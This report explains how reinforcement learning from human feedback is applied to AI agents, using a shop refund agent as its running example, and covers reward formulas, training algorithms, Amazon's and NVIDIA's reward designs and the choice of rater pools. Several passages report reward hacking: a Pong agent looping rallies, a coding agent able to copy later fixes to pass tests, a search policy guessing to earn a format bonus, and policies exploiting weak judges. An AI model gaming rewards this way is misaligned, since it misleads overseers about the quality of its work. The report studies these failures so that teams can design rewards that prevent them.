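# Reinforcement learning from human feedback in applied agent development: procedure, software frameworks and the problem of narrow rater pools

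## What RLHF is and what changes when the model is an agent

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning model on people's judgements of its behaviour. Reinforcement learning in general adjusts a model so that its behaviour earns a higher score, called the reward. It works best when somebody can write the reward as a rule, such as the points in a video game. Many tasks have no such rule. For example, most people can tell a helpful answer from an evasive one, but few could write a program that does so. RLHF therefore uses a second model, the reward model, which learns from people's choices to predict which behaviour they would prefer. The first model is then trained with those predictions as its reward.

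The method became widely known through chatbots. After its initial training on internet text, a language model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), such a model received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida and stray calendar facts. A model that had gone through RLHF and related training gave only the name and the dates of office.

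The model being trained is called the policy because reinforcement learning treats it as a rule that assigns probabilities to its next outputs. In this report, "raters" means the people whose judgements are used in training, whether they are paid annotators, experts, employees or users.

### From simulated robots to language models

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players this way. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds, and picked the better clip in each pair. Each choice took three to five seconds on average. A neural network fitted to the choices supplied the reward. With 700 comparisons, the robots came close to robots trained on the true score. Atari games needed thousands of comparisons, and the results were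 more mixed. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, which had no existing score.

When they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the policy drifted into behaviour that the reward network had never been trained to score. In Pong it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. This is an early case of reward hacking, in which a policy raises the measured reward in a way that does not serve the reward's purpose.

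Several groups then applied the method to text, at first for narrow tasks such as summarising. Most later work copies the version in OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which applied the method to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT.

### The pipeline step by step

RLHF begins with demonstrations. About 40 OpenAI contractors wrote good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, gives the later stages a model whose answers are worth comparing.

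Next, raters ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking breaks down into preference pairs, each with two outputs for the same task and a label for the one the rater preferred. Four answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36, so ranking produces many pairs with little rater effort, though pairs from the same ranking contain much of the same information.

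Then, to train the reward model, the team took a fine-tuned language model, removed its last layer, and had it output a single number for a prompt and an answer. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for the 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computation and partly because training a larger reward model could be unstable.

Reinforcement learning is the last step and needs no new human labels. The policy answered prompts from another set of about 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm shifted the policy towards answers with higher scores. Generating an attempt with the current policy is called a rollout. A team can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's answers and training a new reward model on them.

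Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. The second result was more striking for teams with modest budgets, because the right feedback had made a small model better at following instructions than a much larger one.

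### The two formulas underneath

A reward model has to turn choices into numbers, and the usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each output a hidden reward *r* and makes the probability of a preference depend on the gap between two rewards:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards mean an even split. A gap of 1 in A's favor means raters choose A 73% of the time, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

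The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so the comparisons don't determine the rewards' overall level, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Adding 5 to every reward leaves every prediction unchanged, which means a score of 2.3 is meaningless on its own. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted their scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

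The formula also has no term for the rater. Liu and colleagues note that it assumes all raters share one preference mechanism. If 73% of choices favour A, the fitted gap is 1 whether every rater leans mildly towards A or 73% of raters firmly want A and the rest firmly want B.

The second formula sets the goal for the policy π. For a prompt *x* and an output *y*, training seeks the highest value of

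$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first part is the expected reward. The second is the KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving its output probabilities away from those of a fixed reference model, usually the model produced by the demonstration stage. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for including it. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

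This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*Z(x)* only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each output and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. Suppose the reference model gives a good answer 10% of the time and a poor one 90% of the time, and the good answer's reward is higher by 1. The best policy then gives the good answer 23% of the time with β at 1, 45% with β at 0.5, and more than 99.9% with β at 0.1.

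By the same arithmetic, if the reward model overrates a bad answer by 1, a β of 0.1 multiplies that answer's odds by about 22,000. An output that the reference model gives practically no probability remains very unlikely at any ordinary reward, which is one reason why training on demonstrations comes first.

### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Nobody can compute this solution directly for a language model, because *Z(x)* sums over every possible answer. The common algorithms approximate the solution in different ways.

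*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes outputs more likely when they earn more reward than expected and less likely when they earn less. A second network, the value network, predicts the expected reward. It trains alongside the policy and is typically about as large. PPO limits each update by removing the incentive to change a probability by more than a set fraction, for example 20%.

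Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use the value network. In the version *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the policy attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's score is normalised by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes more by training the policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no rollouts during training. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula cancelled the troublesome *Z(x)*, which made direct training possible.

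### A strict and a loose sense of the word

According to Lambert, people now use "RLHF" colloquially for several overlapping approaches. In the strict sense, it means the sequence above, in which developers train a reward model on human judgements and then use reinforcement learning to train the policy against it. Practitioners often use the term for DPO too, which pursues the same objective without reinforcement learning. They also use it for training on user behaviour, such as clicking a thumbs-up, editing a draft or abandoning a conversation. The loose sense covers all of these and any other training in which human judgements or behaviour steer the policy. Below, "RLHF" without a qualifier means RLHF in the strict sense.

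The distinction matters in practice because in strict RLHF the policy keeps producing new attempts, and the reward model must score attempts unlike any that a rater has seen. This is how the Pong agents went wrong. DPO on a fixed file of pairs avoids this problem, but it also gives the policy no feedback on any new behaviour it learns.

Some reinforcement learning for language models uses no human feedback. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), by the developers of a widely used training library, describes how practice moved from PPO with a learned reward model, to DPO without one, and then to methods such as GRPO on tasks where code can check the result. In ToRL, an example Wolfe discusses in *Agentic RL*, a model learned to solve competition mathematics by writing and running programs. It earned +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and no rater judged its work, so this was not RLHF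 in either sense. Much agent training combines RLHF with this kind of reinforcement learning, so a report that an agent "used RL" does not establish whether human preferences played any part.

### What an agent changes

An agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools, reading the results and talking to a user. For example, a support agent for an online shop can look up orders, read the shop's refund rules and issue refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The agent asks for the order number, looks up the order, finds a 40-dollar kettle delivered twelve days ago, and reads that damaged goods qualify within thirty days if the customer sends a photo. It asks for the photo, receives it, issues the refund and confirms. The full record of messages, tool calls, tool results and the final outcome is called a trajectory.

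InstructGPT trained in a much simpler setting, where the policy wrote one response to a prompt, the reward model scored it, and the episode ended. In the refund case, each action affects what comes next. Wolfe describes this as a difference in state, which for a single answer is just the text so far but for an agent also includes the outside world that its tools can change, here the shop's order database. Tools may also return results that nobody can predict from the text.

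The trajectory now contains text that the policy did not write, which complicates both the training and the mathematics. *CriticSearch* (2025), which concerns agents that answer questions by searching, updates the policy only on its own reasoning, queries and answers, and masks whatever the search engine returned. The refund agent should likewise learn when to look up an order, but not how to predict the database's reply. The exact solution also no longer carries over unchanged to whole trajectories, because training can make a lookup more likely but cannot make a favourable result more likely. The policy therefore has to weigh each action by the rewards it can expect afterwards.

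An agent's actions also have side effects. Issuing a refund moves money, whereas a clumsy sentence in a chatbot's draft does no harm until somebody relies on it. A team will therefore train the agent in a simulated shop, with a separate copy for each rollout. If GRPO's eight attempts at the kettle case share one database, the second attempt's score may reflect a refund that the first already paid. Running many copies at once takes substantial engineering. Wolfe quotes a team training coding agents whose 512 simultaneous containers, each an isolated environment, crashed the software that managed them.

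The reward usually arrives late. In the kettle case, the outcome becomes clear only at the end, after a dozen decisions of unequal quality. The basic form of GRPO gives every token that the policy wrote the same credit, so rewarding a trajectory with a correct refund and a needlessly curt closing message reinforces both. Teams can add rewards for intermediate steps, which Wolfe finds common in agent training. The choice of algorithm remains unsettled. *DeepSeekMath* argues that a reward on the last token alone may make it hard to train a value network that is accurate at every token, which favours GRPO. Yet the developers of GLM-5.2, a recent language model, went back to PPO for long tasks. Their system splits very long trajectories into pieces, and the number and length of these pieces differ between attempts at the same task, the length by a lot, which makes comparison within a group awkward.

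Agents are easier to evaluate in one respect, because code can test whether part of a task was done. This code, called a verifier, can inspect the simulated database and confirm that the agent refunded 40 dollars once, on the right order, and only after the photo arrived. It is less useful for judging whether the agent explained the photo rule kindly or should have made an exception for a loyal customer on day 31, so people still have to evaluate those parts.

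Raters also have more to read when the model is an agent. Christiano and colleagues found that judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length once clips were long enough to follow, and that the reward network learned more per clip from longer clips but less per frame. Their raters could make 700 comparisons in under an hour. If comparing two support trajectories takes ten minutes, which is not slow for two conversations with database records in between, the same 700 comparisons take about 117 hours. Raters with that much to read will be tempted to skim. A rater who reads only the closing messages may well prefer a warm confirmation of a refund that the shop's rules forbade, and the reward model will learn to score it higher.

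## Deciding which parts of the reward need human judgement

The simplest way to keep raters from approving a forbidden refund is to have code check it against the shop's rules instead. Raters can then judge how the agent treated the customer. Amazon and NVIDIA both divided the reward in a similar way for models they trained in 2026. A team doing the same can draw on four sources: verifiers, rubrics that a model scores, learned human preferences, and user behaviour.

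### What each source measures, costs and misses

A verifier measures an outcome that a program can check, such as a passed test or a changed database record. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning for language models, gives the usual case for verifiers, which is that a program returns the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and is unaffected by flattery. The environment, such as the refund agent's simulated shop, usually costs more. A verifier is hard to game only when its check coincides with the goal. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a coding agent that was rewarded for passing hidden tests. The container with the code could also hold later versions of it, including the correct fix, so the agent could have passed by copying. NVIDIA deleted the later versions and blocked the commands that would download them again.

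A rubric is a written list of criteria, and a second model, usually called a judge, decides which of them an attempt meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a common form of the reward. Each criterion *k* has a weight *w*, positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid, and *g* is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not:

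$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose the refund agent should explain the photo rule (weight 3), state the amount (weight 2) and not promise a payment date that it cannot know (weight −1). An attempt that explains the rule, omits the amount and promises no date earns (3 + 1)/6, or 0.67.

Rubrics can score qualities that code cannot check, but the judge model makes mistakes and training amplifies them. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with a weaker judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models then checked the criteria for which the trained model had just begun to earn credit. With the weaker judge, the share of this new credit that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.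 With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The most common error was giving full credit when only half of a two-part criterion was met, so "apologises and explains the photo rule" should be split into two criteria.

A better judge does not fix an incomplete rubric. Even with the stronger judge, evaluators who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while those who judged overall quality without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete than the original's but less accurate and less concise. These were answers to single questions, so the percentages may not carry over to agents, but Amazon saw a related effect. When its team attached about ten criteria to each task, including optional ones, the policy wrote long, redundant responses to cover as many as possible. When the team used only the necessary criteria, the final responses became shorter.

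Somebody also has to write the rubrics. *C2* (2026), which derives them from preference pairs, notes that most existing methods rely on human annotators or proprietary models to write them, which limits how many tasks a team can cover.

A reward model trained on human preferences measures overall quality as raters see it, including trade-offs that nobody wrote down. Raters using the same criteria may weigh them differently from case to case, and the model can learn those weights from their choices, as *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) argues for agents that must repair damage. However, raters need considerable time to judge long trajectories. The reward model is also open to reward hacking, and it misses whatever the raters could not see or did not check.

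User behaviour, such as reopening a complaint or asking for a human, costs little to collect and comes from the people the agent serves. However, it is available only after release and rarely shows why a customer was unhappy.

### Amazon's order: code first, preferences last

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trained a 106-billion-parameter open model without commissioning new human annotation. After supervised fine-tuning on nine million examples, the model went through seven stages of reinforcement learning, each starting where the previous one ended. The scores below are percentages measured just before and just after each stage.

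| Stage | Source of reward | Change on a benchmark for that stage |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Code compares answers or checks puzzles | Graduate-level science questions: 68.2 to 73.5 |
| Coding | Tests | Competitive programming: 68.6 to 75.9 |
| Instruction following | Code and a model judge; every criterion must hold | Instructions over several turns: 31.1 to 55.8 |
| General agent | Code inspects the final database | Retail customer service: 74.0 to 83.8 |
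| Coding agent | Tests | Repairing real software: 65.6 to 67.8 |
| Search agent | A model judge compares the answer with a reference | Hard-to-find facts on the web: 34.2 to 37.2 |
| RLHF | An open reward model | Win rate on hard prompts: 83.1 to 89.1 |

The general agent stage is the closest to the refund case. Amazon took 10,000 tasks from a public collection of 1,000 synthetic environments, each with its own database and about 35 tools on average, and kept about 2,000 that the policy could solve sometimes but not reliably. At the end of each attempt, code inspected the database and returned 1 or 0. The collection also included a model judge to compensate for faults in the environments, but Amazon dropped it because the filter had already removed tasks that no model could solve. Training on this simple reward raised the retail score by almost ten points. However, the customers in that benchmark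 are simulated, so the gain is not evidence that real customers would feel well treated.

The search agent needed a judge because its answers are free text. The judge gave a score between 0 and 1, and the policy could earn a positive reward only after at least two successful tool calls. An earlier version included a bonus for putting an answer in the required format. The policy learned to collect the bonus by guessing without searching, so Amazon removed the bonus.

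Amazon added the RLHF stage because responses had grown longer during training without becoming more useful, and because no earlier stage had checked the final response for harmful or incoherent content. The team used Skywork-Reward-V2, a published reward model with 8 billion parameters, and tried prompts from several sources. With prompts from HelpSteer3, a varied preference dataset, the reward model had difficulty scoring responses consistently, and scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Agentic prompts were also unsuitable because the reward model could not reliably judge whether a response met complex constraints. Amazon settled on 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, an older set of mostly short conversations, and penalised excessive length.

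The win rate on creative writing rose from 38.6% to 53.0%, a larger gain than on hard prompts. A language model judged the responses for both win rates, so they are only indirect evidence of what people would prefer. Two of the three search benchmarks held steady through the RLHF stage, and the third fell by 2.6 points.

The finding on agentic prompts concerns one fairly small reward model, so it does not show that human preferences are useless for training agents. It is still a warning for any team that plans to score trajectories with a downloaded reward model. Such a team also relies on the judgements of raters it did not choose.

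### NVIDIA's order: preferences throughout

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a different arrangement. NVIDIA's first and main stage of reinforcement learning mixed 21 environments and 37 datasets, covering mathematics, code, safety, chat and tool use. Most of the rewards came from verifiers, but throughout, NVIDIA also used a reward model trained on human preferences. NVIDIA then trained software engineering separately, because those attempts take much longer to generate. The next stage used only RLHF, to improve instruction following, robustness and the quality of interaction. The reward model was generative, meaning that it writes out an assessment before scoring. NVIDIA trained it on HelpSteer3, votes from the public chatbot comparison site LMArena and newly collected preferences.

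In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA again began the larger model's reinforcement learning with a joint stage that sent each sample to the verifier or reward model for its environment. After 120 training steps, NVIDIA branched off several specialist copies, called teachers. It trained one on agentic tasks in full working environments and another on reasoning. It trained an "alignment teacher" mainly by RLHF, using a reward model to compare the teacher's responses with a fixed response from another open model, Gemma 4.

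NVIDIA then used distillation to merge the specialists' skills into the main model. The main model wrote responses, and training raised the probability of each token to which the relevant teacher gave a higher probability than the main model did, and lowered the others. The alignment teacher's share of the prompts rose from 20% in the first round to 30% in the second because chat quality had improved more slowly than agentic skill and reasoning.

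NVIDIA's accounts of these stages don't include scores from before and after RLHF, so RLHF's separate contribution is unclear. Nemotron 3.5 Super scores 52.7 on NVIDIA's internal chat benchmark, while the much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra scores 34.3. On IFBench, a test of precise instruction following, Super scores 70.9 and Ultra scores 82.9. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute either difference to the alignment teacher.

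Amazon and NVIDIA disagree about timing. Chang and colleagues at Amazon put RLHF last so that the policy would have less time to exploit a reward that is easy to game. They used a judge early for instruction following because the model already did that fairly well, which left little room for gaming. NVIDIA mixed its environments because training on one at a time caused severe regressions elsewhere. Amazon's order doesn't protect against such regressions, as its team acknowledges, because every later stage changes the same parameters. Neither company has published a comparison of both orders on the same model. A small team can follow Amazon's order at low cost, provided it repeats the code-checked tests after the RLHF stage.

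### People who write the tasks

Human judgement can enter before the agent's first attempt, when somebody decides what the task is and what counts as success. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026) reports five training runs at Surge AI, each on one set of tasks that the company's experts built. Surge sells such data, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

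The five sets covered software engineering, complex written requests, tool use in a simulated company, professional charts and long documents. Experts wrote the change requests for the software tasks, the rubrics for the written requests and documents, and the reference answers for the charts. Hidden tests scored the software tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol judged the other four sets. No person rated attempts during training, so this was not strictly RLHF.

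For written requests and documents, the reward was (*c* + 0.5*a*)/1.5, where *c* is the share of criteria met and *a* is 1 if the attempt meets all of them and 0 otherwise. Meeting nine criteria out of ten earns 0.6 and meeting all ten earns 1, so meeting the last remaining criterion adds far more than meeting any other. In the simulated company, the rubric also listed what must not change. An attempt that changed any of these things earned zero or less, however much else it got right.

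Each run improved on the starting model in its own field. Gains on the twelve main benchmarks ranged from 4.5 to 13.8 percentage points, and the 95% interval excluded zero for eleven of them. The tool-use run raised the pass rate from 14.8% to 27.5% on AutomationBench, another group's set of office tasks scored by code. One task was to send statements to clients who owed money, following the firm's standard policy. A manager had set a minimum balance in an inbox message. The original model never opened the inbox and sent a statement to a client whose balance was below the minimum. The trained model read the message first and sent only the correct statement.

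A model trained on the document tasks also did better on AutomationBench, by 8 points, but the share of tasks in which it broke at least one rule rose from 34.7% to 40.0%. With the tool-use training, that share fell from 37.3% to 32.5%. The results probably differed because only the tool-use rubrics penalised forbidden changes.

Customer support improved least of AutomationBench's six departments, from 20% to 25%, with an interval of −2 to +13 points for the change. The coding run made no measurable difference on SWE-bench Verified, an older software benchmark. No run used comparable tasks written by non-experts or by a model, so the gains do not show how much the expertise contributed. Amazon's general agent improved on synthetic tasks without any new expert writing.

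### Sorting the refund agent's criteria

NVIDIA's *Mastering Agentic Techniques*, a guide for developers, recommends that a team decide which behaviour it wants more of and how to measure it before choosing an algorithm. For the refund agent, that means listing the criteria and deciding how to score each one. If the shop's records settle a criterion, code should score it. If they don't, but careful readers would agree on a yes-or-no answer from the transcript, the criterion can go into a rubric. Raters score the criteria that meet neither condition.

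| What the agent should do | Source of reward | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund 40 dollars once, on the right order | Code | Compare the database before and after |
| Wait for the photo before paying | Code | Check the order of events in the trajectory |
| Leave other orders alone | Code | Look for any other changed record |
| Say why it needs a photo | Rubric | A judge reads the messages |
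| Promise nothing that the rules forbid | Rubric | A judge reads the messages beside the rules |
| Strike the right tone with an annoyed customer | Raters | Compare two attempts that passed the code checks |
| Decide on a loyal customer's request on day 31 | Code, then raters | Enforce the managers' limit, then compare attempts within it |

The team must then combine the scores, and simply adding them is risky. *RL-ADA* (2026), which trains a dialogue agent for businesses, deducts 1.2 for a missed identity check and 1.8 for failing to use a required tool, then adds a judge's score between −2 and +2. A high judge's score can therefore outweigh a missed identity check. It is safer to make the code checks a gate, as Surge did with its prohibitions, so that an attempt that pays a forbidden refund gets no credit for a pleasant manner. The gate also saves rater time, because nobody needs to compare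 attempts that have already failed. The code must penalise wrongful refusals as well as wrongful refunds, because otherwise the agent can pass by refusing every refund.

NVIDIA advises running the reward on 50 to 100 outputs before training and inspecting the scores by hand. The team can also ask a few people to mark the same rubric criteria as the judge. If the people agree with one another but not with the judge, the team needs a clearer criterion or a better judge. If the people disagree with one another, the criterion is a matter of preference and should be left to the raters.

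The case of the customer on day 31 involves authority as well as preference. The shop's managers should decide whether the agent may ever go past thirty days, and code can enforce whatever limit they set. Within that limit, somebody still has to judge whether this customer deserves an exception, and support staff may well judge differently from customers.

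## Choosing the raters

Before recruiting raters, a team has to decide whose answer it wants in a case like day 31. That depends on what the raters' judgements are for. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers rarely spell this out.

### What raters are for

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. In the extension model, raters stand in for designers who lack the time to judge thousands of cases. They should answer as the designers would, and the designers may overrule them at will. In the evidence model, raters know something that the designers don't, so their judgements give the designers a reason to change their minds. In the authority model, raters have a say because they represent the people whom the system affects. Their decision counts, as a majority vote does, even if nobody can show that it is correct.

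The choice of raters depends on whether their ratings are evidence about facts or about preferences. Raters need expertise to judge whether a medicine dose is right. Those who rate what a community finds offensive need no special qualification, but as a group they should resemble that community.

Authority is the hardest role for raters to fill, since it seems odd to say that they have authority over a company that writes their instructions and pays them. Coyne answers that organisations do create bodies that can bind them, as governments do with independent agencies. But the raters must then be a random or representative selection, which excludes annotators chosen because a vendor has them available. The company must also accept the raters' decisions. Consulting a random sample of customers gives them no authority if the company can ignore their answers, as it can with a survey.

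A pool chosen for one role can be useless for another. For example, a team that removes raters for disagreeing with it cannot present the remaining judgements as the public's view. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Ouyang and colleagues ranked sample answers themselves and generally wanted candidates to agree with them at least 75% of the time. But they also asked candidates which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise, because the law did not let the researchers hire by demographic criteria. That question treats raters as a source of knowledge the researchers lacked.

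Coyne advises splitting the judgement into separate questions and recruiting raters for each one. If a fact settles the question, the team needs experts. If a community's standards settle it, the team needs a sample of that community. If reasonable people disagree and nothing settles it, either extension or authority can fit. Applying this advice to the refund agent gives four different rater pools.

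| Question | Role of the raters | Whom to recruit | How to check the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this customer deserve an exception on day 31, within the managers' limit? | Extension | Experienced support staff | Compare their answers with cases the managers have decided |
| Was the agent right about whether a cracked kettle is safe to use? | Evidence about facts | People trained in electrical safety | See whether they agree with one another |
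| Which reply would an annoyed customer rather receive? | Evidence about preferences | A cross-section of customers | Compare the sample with the customer base |
| Should returning customers get more leniency than new ones? | Authority | Customers drawn at random | Confirm that the draw was random and that the shop kept to the result |

Some of these assignments are debatable. Day 31 could go to customers, since they bear any unfairness, but the shop pays for the refund and answers for the decision. Coyne treats both a company's ownership and its accountability as reasons for extension. Tone could go to extension, which Coyne leans towards for matters of style because a company may choose how its product speaks. However, the shop's managers presumably want a tone that customers like, and Coyne argues that designers who want to follow another group's preferences should pick raters whose preferences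 match that group's, in this case customers'.

Raters can legitimately disagree on the last two questions in the table, so Coyne advises against testing these pools by how well they match the designers' answers or how often the raters agree.

### Hired contractors

OpenAI hired the contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data vendor. It kept the pool to about 40 people so that its researchers could stay in close contact with raters who worked full time. Its description of them comes from a voluntary survey that 19 answered. Fourteen were under 35, none was 65 or older, and 17 had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% (four people), and Americans 17%.

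Later accounts have presented these figures as more certain than they are. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers align their models, reports that 53% of the contractors were in Southeast Asia. In the original, 53% is the share of respondents who described their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. The same survey found no further information about raters for GPT-4 or later work.

The contractors were only one of several groups whose preferences influenced the model. Researchers wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's business customers supplied most of the prompts for the comparisons, and for most of the project these customers came from a waiting list whose first members were OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues add that such customers may want things their own users don't, such as more time spent on a platform. A company that builds support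 agents for shops faces the same problem, because the shops that pay for the agents may want different things from the shoppers who use them.

OpenAI used a similar workforce to train an early model resembling today's agents. *WebGPT* (2021) describes this model, which answered questions by browsing the web. Ten contractors from Upwork and 46 from Surge AI supplied its demonstrations and comparisons after a paid trial of a few hours. Because the work was hard, most had at least an undergraduate degree. Each comparison took about ten minutes on average.

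### Tracing one dataset to its raters

A team that downloads a preference dataset or a reward model also relies on the raters behind it. HelpSteer3, which NVIDIA released in 2025, is a good dataset to trace because the company uses it, together with LMArena votes, for models that act as agents. One is Nemotron 3 Super. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes another, which was trained to call workplace tools and repair software.

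Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions, whom two vendors recruited and managed.

| Part of the dataset | Samples | Vendor | Extra entry requirement | Most common locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | Scale AI | None | US 57%, UK 17%, Canada 11% |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | Scale AI | Relevant degree | US 59%, UK 17%, Canada 10% |
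| Code | 8,857 | Scale AI | Work as a software engineer | US 25%, India 20%, Egypt 15% |
| Languages other than English | 8,063 | Translated | Fluency | China 13%, South Korea 7%, Taiwan 6% |

Most of the data is less varied than the total of 77 countries suggests. In the general part, which is the largest and the closest to customer support, 85% of the raters lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. India accounted for 2.8% and Africa for about 0.1%. These are shares of people, so they don't show who made most of the judgements.

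Wang and colleagues report the raters' vendor, entry requirement and location, but not their ages, genders or incomes, or whether any had worked in customer service. A shop therefore can't check whether the raters resemble its customers, or reweight their ratings if they don't.

The dataset also covers a narrow range of material. The guidelines required raters to skip any task that needed internet access, files or other software, and any request for medical, legal or financial advice. The raters judged final replies in conversations, not trajectories with tool calls.

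NVIDIA then removed much of the disagreement when it processed the ratings. Three to five people had rated each sample on a scale from −3 to 3, where the sign shows which reply they preferred and the size shows how strongly. NVIDIA kept the three ratings closest to one another and dropped the sample if even those differed by more than two points, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something. The remaining ratings reach a weighted kappa of 0.89, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment, quality control and this filtering. The filter would tend to remove cases like the refund on day 31, so the kappa is a poor measure of how far the 6,400 people agreed before filtering.

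### Visitors and volunteers

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, gets its votes from whoever visits the site. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one, for a tie, or for neither. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the site picks the models and reveals their names only after the vote, so reputation can't sway the choice. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that in 2023 the site neither paid visitors nor required them to register.

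In 2025 LMArena released 140,000 votes from April to July. The prompts were in more than 100 languages, with slightly more than half in English (LMArena, 2025). The main fields for each vote cover the conversation, the result and the type of prompt, but not the voter's country, age or occupation. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a critique of private evaluators, objects that outsiders cannot learn the voters' demographics or education. In *Chatbot Arena*, the site's founders guessed that the voters would mostly be hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models.

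The French government runs a similar site with a similar skew. According to *compar:IA* (2026), its users tend to have an existing interest in AI or digital tools, and outreach through schools and institutions has reinforced this. Visitors may also write short prompts to test the models, not to get something done. Reweighting by age or country would not fix that, because someone who is only comparing two models has no reason to mind a third request for the photo, while the owner of a broken kettle who wants 40 dollars back does.

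Opening a project to everyone does not produce a balanced pool either. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) describes a volunteer project that surveyed its contributors through its Discord channel. The 270 respondents varied widely in education and knowledge of AI, but were overwhelmingly men. Active members were probably the most likely to answer, so the respondents may not represent all contributors.

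### Staff and customers

A shop's own support staff know its refund rules, the exceptions managers have granted and the tricks some customers try, knowledge that raters from public datasets or vendors lack. Airbnb, for example, used 40 of its own support agents as raters. Staff are the natural choice for extension, but they see complaints from the company's side and may prefer a reply that closes the case quickly, even if the customer would have liked a fuller explanation.

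Customers can say how a reply feels to receive. They usually can't tell whether it followed the rules, but the code checks cover that. Customers who accept an invitation to rate conversations probably like the shop more than average, and those who gave up halfway through a complaint won't be on the list unless the team looks for them.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper that preceded InstructGPT, argued that raters should include members of the groups a model will affect, especially on tasks where people might disagree about the right behaviour. Its survey covered 21 raters, 45% of them American and 30% Filipino.

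### Ways in which a pool can be narrow

Whether a rater pool is narrow depends on the question and on the target population, the people the agent will serve or affect. Six electrical engineers may be enough to judge advice about a cracked kettle, but a group of engineers that size is a poor guide to what customers find rude.

Raters' country and language are separate criteria. HelpSteer3's code raters live mainly in the United States, India and Egypt, but all of the dataset's coding prompts are in English. If a shop that sells in Mexico hires Spanish speakers in Madrid, the raters will share its customers' language but may have different expectations about how formally an agent should write.

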